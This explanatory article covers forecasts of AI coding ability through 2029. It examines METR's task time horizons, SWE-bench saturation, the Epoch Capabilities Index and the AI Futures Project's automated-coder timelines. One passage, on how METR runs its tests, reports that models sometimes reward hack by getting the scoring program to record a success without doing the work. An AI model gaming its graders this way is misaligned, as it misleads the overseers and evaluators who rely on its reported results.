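# Forecasts of AI Coding Ability to 2029, and Whether to Plan Around Them

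## What is being forecast

Forecasts of AI coding ability predict when AI systems will be able to do most or all of a software engineer's work. Many start from a trend reported by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software task the best systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Some forecasters extend this trend and others give reasons to expect it to change, and their dates range from 2027 to the 2040s and later. The dates matter to programmers and people studying to become programmers. They also matter because AI is itself software, so a system that can program can help build its successor.

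### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, with tools that let it open a project's files, edit them, run the program, read the error message and try again, over many steps and with little or no human help. Programmers using early chatbots typed a request, got a few lines of code back and pasted them into a text editor themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company's staff use its own model, Claude, gives an example of what people mean by an AI "agent". A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce AI models. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix.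 This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example and sells the product, so the case is hardly typical.

### Benchmarks, and why software is easy to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The best known one for programming is SWE-bench, which is built from bugs that were reported and fixed in real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives the code as it stood before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The graders then run two groups of tests, so no person needs to read the patch. The first group failed before the real fix and must now pass, which shows that the bug is gone. The second group passed before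 and must still pass, which shows that the patch has broken nothing else that the tests cover.

Programmers call a task like this verifiable because a computer can check the result. Much of programming is verifiable to some degree. Judging a legal brief or a marketing plan takes an expert, who costs money and may well disagree with other experts, so it is much harder to measure how much AI has improved at writing them.

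Developers can also use the same checks to train the model. In this form of reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt a problem many times, run the tests on each attempt, and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Tests cost little to run, so developers can repeat this at enormous scale. AI is therefore very likely to be further along in coding than in work that nobody can score automatically, which makes progress in coding a poor guide to how soon AI will master everything else.

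Scores on SWE-bench itself have risen very fast. When the benchmark came out in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The later score is for SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as a human-checked subset of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI released this subset in August 2024 to remove faults in the original set. Removing them made it easier to score well, but that can explain only a small part of the rise.

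The remaining fifth of the problems is less informative than it looks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and their answers. OpenAI has therefore stopped using the benchmark, and Epoch now rates it "Flawed".

Anthropic considers SWE-bench saturated, which means that its tasks no longer separate the best systems from each other. Most benchmarks eventually saturate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an older general-knowledge test on which the best model scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Saturation is a problem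 for forecasters, who need a measure that keeps working as the systems improve.

### How much code AI writes

The companies' own records also show AI writing more of their code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, counting code that AI generates and engineers then approve. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

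Both companies are reporting their own figures and sell the tools in question. Other figures are lower, though also older. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. It also cites a January 2026 study in the journal *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects.

The percentage of code lines written by AI doesn't measure how much of the work it does. An engineer may decide what to build, describe it to an agent, read the result and send it back twice, yet every line still counts as AI-written. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

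Pichai has since rejected the measure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, from October 2026, quotes him calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI is now involved in every part of the code. He prefers to talk about results. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that in the four weeks after Google gave its engineers Argon, its newest AI system, they submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer. These are better measures, but four weeks is a short time, and Mint points out that the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

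### The measures and the milestones

Benchmark percentages are poorly suited to forecasting because a score can't rise above 100% and, as Lee notes, there is no obvious way to say how much harder one benchmark is than another. METR avoided these problems by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled human. An AI system's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%.

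One of METR's tasks, which Lee describes, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The programmer has to write custom code for a graphics chip without breaking any of the program's existing features. Human programmers take about eight hours. If an AI system succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though that estimate has a very wide margin of error.

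An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR analyzed the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

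Time horizons come from tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and building AI models. For AI ability in general, many forecasters look at the **Epoch Capabilities Index**, or ECI, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. It then gives each model a single score, with more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. This lets forecasters compare old and new models even if every benchmark used to test the old model has since saturated. The units are arbitrary and, as with chess ratings, there is no maximum. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A 20-point gap is therefore roughly the difference in ability between those two models, and can't be converted into hours or percentages.

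Forecasters also need an event to put a date on. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, uses one it calls the **automated coder**. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as the full automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a more precise test, which is met when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

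Suppose a leading AI company had to choose between its engineers with no AI and its AI with no engineers. As long as it would pick the engineers, the automated coder has not arrived. No real company faces this choice, so a company could pass the milestone without dismissing anybody, and its engineers could still be doing useful work. The definition concerns only the handful of firms that have the best models and a staff used to working with them. A bank with 30-year-old software might be years behind. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, meaning that each thought the milestone as likely to come before his date as after it.

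The AI Futures Project applies the same sort of test to research. The **superhuman AI researcher** arrives when a company would rather have its AI researchers without any humans than the best human researchers without any AI. This is a higher bar because research also takes taste, which is a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic says humans are still better at this. In the AI Futures Project's model, the superhuman researcher's taste sets off a second phase in which AI research speeds up further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it does not predict what would happen after the superhuman researcher arrives.

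### Task, job and employment

People who quote these measures often infer that because AI can do a task, it can do a software engineer's job, and that firms will therefore employ fewer engineers, but each inference needs its own evidence.

Benchmarks and time horizons are evidence about fairly tidy tasks, where somebody has already written down the problem and decided what counts as success. In Anthropic's description of how an engineer's work changes with experience, a beginner is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Most SWE-bench problems are like fixing the export button. In a sample METR examined, the fixes that the projects had actually adopted changed about 17 lines of code on average.

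AI-written code can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests and would have rejected many of them.

A job also involves knowing things that nobody has written down. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who see the code for the first time, and warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The experienced employee knows why the code looks the way it does and whom to ask about it. Goals also change during a project, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. A long time horizon alone therefore doesn't show that AI can do the job. AI may still be able to,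 and the automated coder is a forecast that it will at a few companies.

Employment depends on economics as well as on what AI can do. If agents let one engineer do the work of three, a firm can build the same software with a third of the staff or keep the staff and build three times as much. The outcome depends on how much more software people want once it becomes cheaper. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of a company of 1,000, which could lead to mass layoffs, many new companies of that smaller size, or both.

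Employment can also change before the technology does. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that chief executives had radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. A firm that stops hiring junior engineers because it expects AI to take over their work changes the job market even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

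### The two questions

The two questions are what AI will be able to do in software by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and whether people should change their career, study or savings plans now because of the forecasts.

How likely a forecast is to come true does not settle whether to plan around it. Someone who gives full automation by 2029 only a one-in-ten chance might still decide to save a bit more, since the extra savings will be useful anyway. A student who thinks it more likely than not might stay in a computer science degree, because quitting would set them back if the forecast is wrong, and it isn't clear which other degree would be safer if the forecast is right.

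## How task length is measured and extended into the future

METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI system from the tasks the system passed and failed, then fits a trend line to the horizons of the best systems by release date. Forecasters extend that line into the future. An error in one system's horizon affects a forecast very differently from an error in the line's slope.

### Timing people and AI on the same tasks

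Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest take around 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so people and AI systems can attempt the same tasks.

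METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

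Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. In HCAST, the suite that supplies most of the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. When METR has too few successes, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two UC Berkeley statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR does this for 29% of the tasks in its current suite.

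METR then runs each model as an agent six times on every task, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where the model gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work. They can re-score the runs they catch. If a model cheats often, its horizon could change considerably depending on whether reviewers count those runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

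Six runs of the same task also provide less information than six different tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if every run were independent, a given system's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. Repeating a task mostly gives the same result as the first run, so the number of different tasks limits the precision of a horizon far more than the number of runs does.

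### From success rates to a time horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *p(t)* is the system's predicted chance of success. The number α rises with the system's ability, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore 2 to the power α/β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (α − ln 4)/β.

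Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve predicts that it will succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, or roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which was the typical ratio for systems in the original paper.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the end of 2025, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The first figure was a record, but the second was about the same as for older models, so somebody who wanted an agent to work unsupervised would have seen little progress.

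METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, points out that the curve doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. The paper also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time people take to solve a problem. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The choice of problems and of people to time is a bigger concern, since the horizons depend on both.

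METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log_2 h(d)=\log_2 h_0+\frac{d-d_0}{T}$$

The horizon at the starting date *d₀* is *h₀*, and *T* is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The first fit doesn't use release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the results rather than an assumption built into METR's model of success.

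### The published results

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Besides the seven-month doubling time, the paper reported that growth may have sped up in 2024, with horizons doubling every three to five months. However, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this estimate rested on only six data points.

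The paper repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified and found an even shorter doubling time. One possible reason is that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for its easy problems. That would make the early models' horizons look shorter than they were, and the growth since then look faster.

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. It also moved the tests to new software, though this had only a small effect. The horizons of models that hadn't themselves changed moved anyway, as these 50% horizons in minutes show:

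| AI system | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

In METR's retest, the time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but that figure uses the old horizons for the three oldest models, which METR hadn't retested.

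METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better. Still, replacing some of the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, with no change in the AI systems. The two suites also overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's data, counts 155 tasks that appear in both and warns against treating the second suite as an independent replication of the first.

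The 89-day figure deserves particular caution because it comes from the shortest period and the fewest models. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range for the doubling time since 2024.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty added to a statistical fit to stop scarce data from producing extreme curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it delays the trend by less than six weeks.

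### Where the tests run out

To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed few tasks, and according to Lee, the confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. A faulty scoring program in one or two of those five could shift the estimate considerably.

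The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them. The other 26 have estimated times, because timing four people on a single 30-hour task takes up to 120 hours of professional work, and some of those people will fail.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that METR would have to add much longer tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". Forecasters should treat this as a minimum, because the suite can't show how far the model's horizon extends beyond 16 hours.

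The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos has exhausted the suite only at the 50% level. He argues that there would be plenty of room left if METR required 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%. That horizon falls among shorter tasks, for which METR has more examples and better human times, so it should stay measurable for longer. At 95%, the models also have plenty of room to improve, but METR would have difficulty measuring the improvement, for the same reasons that it doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

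METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. The human times for the longer tasks are again estimates, so the update covers longer tasks but doesn't fully settle how long they really take people.

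### A worked projection

A projected horizon is the starting value doubled once for every doubling time that passes. February 2026 to December 2027 is 22 months, which is five and a half doublings if the doubling time is four months. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of about 45, from 12 hours to about 540 hours.

The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and applies four doubling times. Seven months is the original estimate, and four months is a little shorter than METR's doubling time since 2023. The LessWrong post's title puts growth at tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The 89-day doubling time is METR's January estimate for the period since 2024.

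| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 106 hours | 350 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 4 months | 540 hours | 4,300 hours | 35,000 hours |
| 3.6 months | 830 hours | 8,400 hours | 84,000 hours |
| 89 days | 2,200 hours | 38,000 hours | 650,000 hours |

Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month. At that rate, the forecasts for December 2027 range from under three weeks of work to 13 months, and those for December 2028 from two months to 19 years. The fastest projection gives a horizon about 21 times as long as the slowest at the end of 2027, about 110 times at the end of 2028 and more than 500 times at the end of 2029. The 2029 forecasts, in the last column, are mostly a reason not to extend these lines so far. A horizon of 650,000 hours would mean tasks that take one person more than 300 years, and nobody has timed a person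 on tasks anywhere near that long.

The disagreement looks smaller when the growth rates are converted to dates. The 50% horizon reaches one working month in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, a range of little more than a year. For a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the range widens to late 2027 through mid-2030.

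Even the slow rate now gives an earlier date for a one-month horizon than the original paper did. Kwa and colleagues expected it between late 2028 and early 2031, but the best models have since improved faster than their trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to a little over three hours a year later, but Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours. Some of that lead may be noise, since the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is five hours.

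An error in the starting point shifts every projected date by the same amount, however far the forecast goes. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, every date in a projection with a four-month doubling time comes about five months later. If it was 66 hours, every date comes about ten months earlier. An error in the doubling time grows with every doubling, which is why the rows of the table differ so much.

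The same reasoning applies if METR has misjudged how long tasks take people. If every task really took a tenth of the time METR assigns to it, all the horizons would be ten times too long, and the trend would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is 13 months at the four-month rate and 23 months at the seven-month rate. The slope would stay the same. It would change if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, and the long tasks are the ones whose human times METR has mostly had to estimate.

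All these dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is nine months if horizons double every four months and 16 months if they double every seven. If the gap is as wide as it was in METR's first test of Opus 4.5, the delay is about 14 months or two years, respectively.

### The shape of the curve

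The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Growth could instead be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon would be about 2,300 hours in December 2027, compared with 540 under steady four-month doubling. By December 2028 it would be over three million hours, compared with 4,300. It would become infinite in June 2029, because an infinite number of these doublings would take only 40 months in total.

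METR's formula allows an infinite horizon, so reaching one is not reason enough to reject the curve. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as α is positive. At an infinite horizon, the system's success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer, but the system may still fail some tasks and need not be able to do anything a person can't.

The opposite possibility is that the horizon's growth over time follows an S-shaped curve, starting out exponential and then leveling off. (This is separate from the logistic curve in METR's first step, which describes how one system's success falls with task length.) With the same 12-hour start and an initial doubling time of four months, a horizon that levels off at 1,000 hours reaches about 355 hours in December 2027 and 815 in December 2028. One that levels off at 10,000 hours reaches about 520 and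 3,000.

Nobody could tell these curves apart in the first few months. After six months, pure exponential growth gives 34 hours and the curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling gives 33, a difference too small to detect when the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR similarly doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to distrust any particular ceiling, but they aren't evidence that no ceiling exists.

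METR also tested a straight line and a hyperbola, which is a superexponential curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. But that test covered models only up to March 2025, and the doubling times METR has published since then are shorter for later starting years: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A superexponential curve would produce this pattern. So would a single change of pace around 2024, with steady exponential growth before and after it. There are too few models so far to tell which is right, and the two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2029. The LessWrong post instead forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

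### Converting ECI scores into hours

Some forecasters estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because METR's suite ran short of hard tasks and METR tests only some models. METR's August 2026 list of recent models without a horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To fill such gaps, forecasters fit a line to the logarithm of the METR horizon against the ECI score, using the models that have both, and then read off a horizon for any model that has only a score.

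The slope of that line is the number of ECI points per doubling. If it is about five points for the 80% horizon, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, so GPT-5's 80% horizon should be about 16 times as long. At four points per doubling, the same gap corresponds to five doublings, or a factor of 32. Over 40 points, the two slopes give factors of 256 and 1,024. The effect of a small error in the conversion therefore grows with the size of the gap, just as the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast.

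The conversion is least reliable for models whose horizons are beyond the range METR can measure, which is where forecasters need it most. Its slope comes from models within that range, and there are no reliable horizons beyond it to check the conversion against. The index also covers many subjects besides software, so a model that has improved mainly at coding may have a longer horizon than its score suggests. Mythos Preview may be an example. Its METR horizon caused much alarm, but Marcus cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam on which the model is not far off the ECI trend.

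In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of task AI can complete in real research work, and that METR's own chart is misleading for the same reason. His evidence, which comes from inside OpenAI and Google, concerns how realistic the tests are. Even a perfect conversion from ECI scores to time horizons could only predict how a model would do on METR's tasks.

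### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Every doubling of a model's time horizon has the same height on METR's chart. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether the two increases really are equal.

They used item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to work out how hard a question is from who gets it right. The method gives each task a difficulty score based on which AI systems solve it, and gives each system an ability score based on which tasks it solves. Nguyen and Fithian could then plot difficulty for AI against the time people need. METR's method assumes that this relationship is a straight line once human time is on a logarithmic scale. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that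 could bend wherever the data required:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The function *f* converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for AI. It turned out to be close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly any harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI systems than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones.

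A flexible curve always fits the data it was drawn from at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both versions of their model did better than an improved form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

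The paper's results suggest that the recent speed-up did not come from models passing quickly through the flat stretch, where extra minutes are easy to gain. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and placed them beside METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical. Because METR assumed a straight line, it had in effect plotted each system's ability and labelled it in hours. The evidence that ability on METR's tasks has risen is therefore stronger than the evidence for the number of hours attached to it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, either.

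Estimates beyond about 30 hours are more doubtful because the suite has no longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the straight line. The curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one. Suppose each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty for AI as a doubling below 30 hours. If ability keeps rising at the rate that now doubles the horizon every four months, the projection for December 2027 falls from 540 hours to about 130. A flat stretch would raise it well above 540. Every figure in the projection table is above 30 hours, so all of them depend on a part of the curve that the 228 tasks don't cover.

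## The view that coding will be automated by about 2027 or 2028

Many people who expect AI to take over coding by about 2027 or 2028 start from METR's finding that time horizons have been doubling every few months. If that continues, a system will eventually have a long enough horizon to do the work of an AI company's software engineers. They then expect that system to speed up AI research, so that further improvements come sooner than the old trend would suggest. The AI Futures Project has built this reasoning into explicit models and revises its dates publicly.

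### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This AI is as productive as the company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. The group now forecasts the automated coder instead, which is a lower bar.

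Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* expected this to happen in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of them, explains that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later medians. It suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

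The forecasts got later during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (AI that can do almost everything) was 2027 in January, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group thought autonomous coding likely in the early 2030s. The group then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, slightly in August and much more in April and November.

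### From a time horizon to a date

The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) begins with a simple calculation. The forecaster takes the best current 80% horizon and its doubling time, guesses the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and counts the doublings in between.

The model then changes how fast those doublings arrive. Progress may slow because AI companies can't keep adding chips and staff at the present rate, or speed up because AI helps to build better AI. Later doublings may also be easier than earlier ones.

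To combine these effects, the model uses "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the chips, effective compute doubles. The model estimates how much effective compute would produce the required horizon, then simulates how soon a leading company would reach that amount. As AI does more of the coding, the simulated company can run experiments sooner and improve its software faster.

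The benefit is limited because faster coding doesn't give the company more chips for experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. The model behind *AI 2027* had neglected both problems. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, it predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027. The December model, with his new settings, predicted December 2031.

About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it can automate coding, a change that included fixing a bug. Counting the chips needed for experiments added another year, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added one, and revising estimates, mostly of how horizons grow, added the last. The authors write that these improvements to the model changed their views more than the new evidence did. A date from such a model therefore depends heavily on how its authors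 think research works. METR counts 33 parameters in this model, and the authors acknowledge choosing many of them by intuition.

### Why the requirement fell from three years to one

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo, but not Lifland, also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

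Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because a model with a horizon measured in hours was already more useful than he had expected. He no longer thought that an AI would need to manage three-year projects before it could replace the engineers. A horizon has to double about 1.6 times to grow from one year to three, so the cut brings the date forward by a little over six months if each doubling takes four months.

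The next table shows how much each assumption matters. It assumes an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours in February 2026, which is a fifth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out the rest of the group's model, including any help from AI, so the dates are illustrations, not the group's forecasts. The 130-year requirement is close to the one Lifland used in December.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
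|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | July 2030 | May 2029 | April 2028 |
| 3 years | April 2031 | November 2029 | June 2028 |
| 130 years | October 2033 | September 2031 | November 2028 |

With a three-year requirement, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 17 months, far more than the change in the requirement does. If each doubling is also shorter than the last, the requirement hardly matters. Raising it from one year to 130 years then delays the date by only about seven months, compared with more than two years if the doubling time stays at four months.

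The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether growth is superexponential. Kokotajlo argues that it is. He thinks a horizon should mean that you should hire a person for tasks much longer than it and use the AI for tasks much shorter. He expects AI to eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. Steady exponential growth would never reach an infinite horizon.

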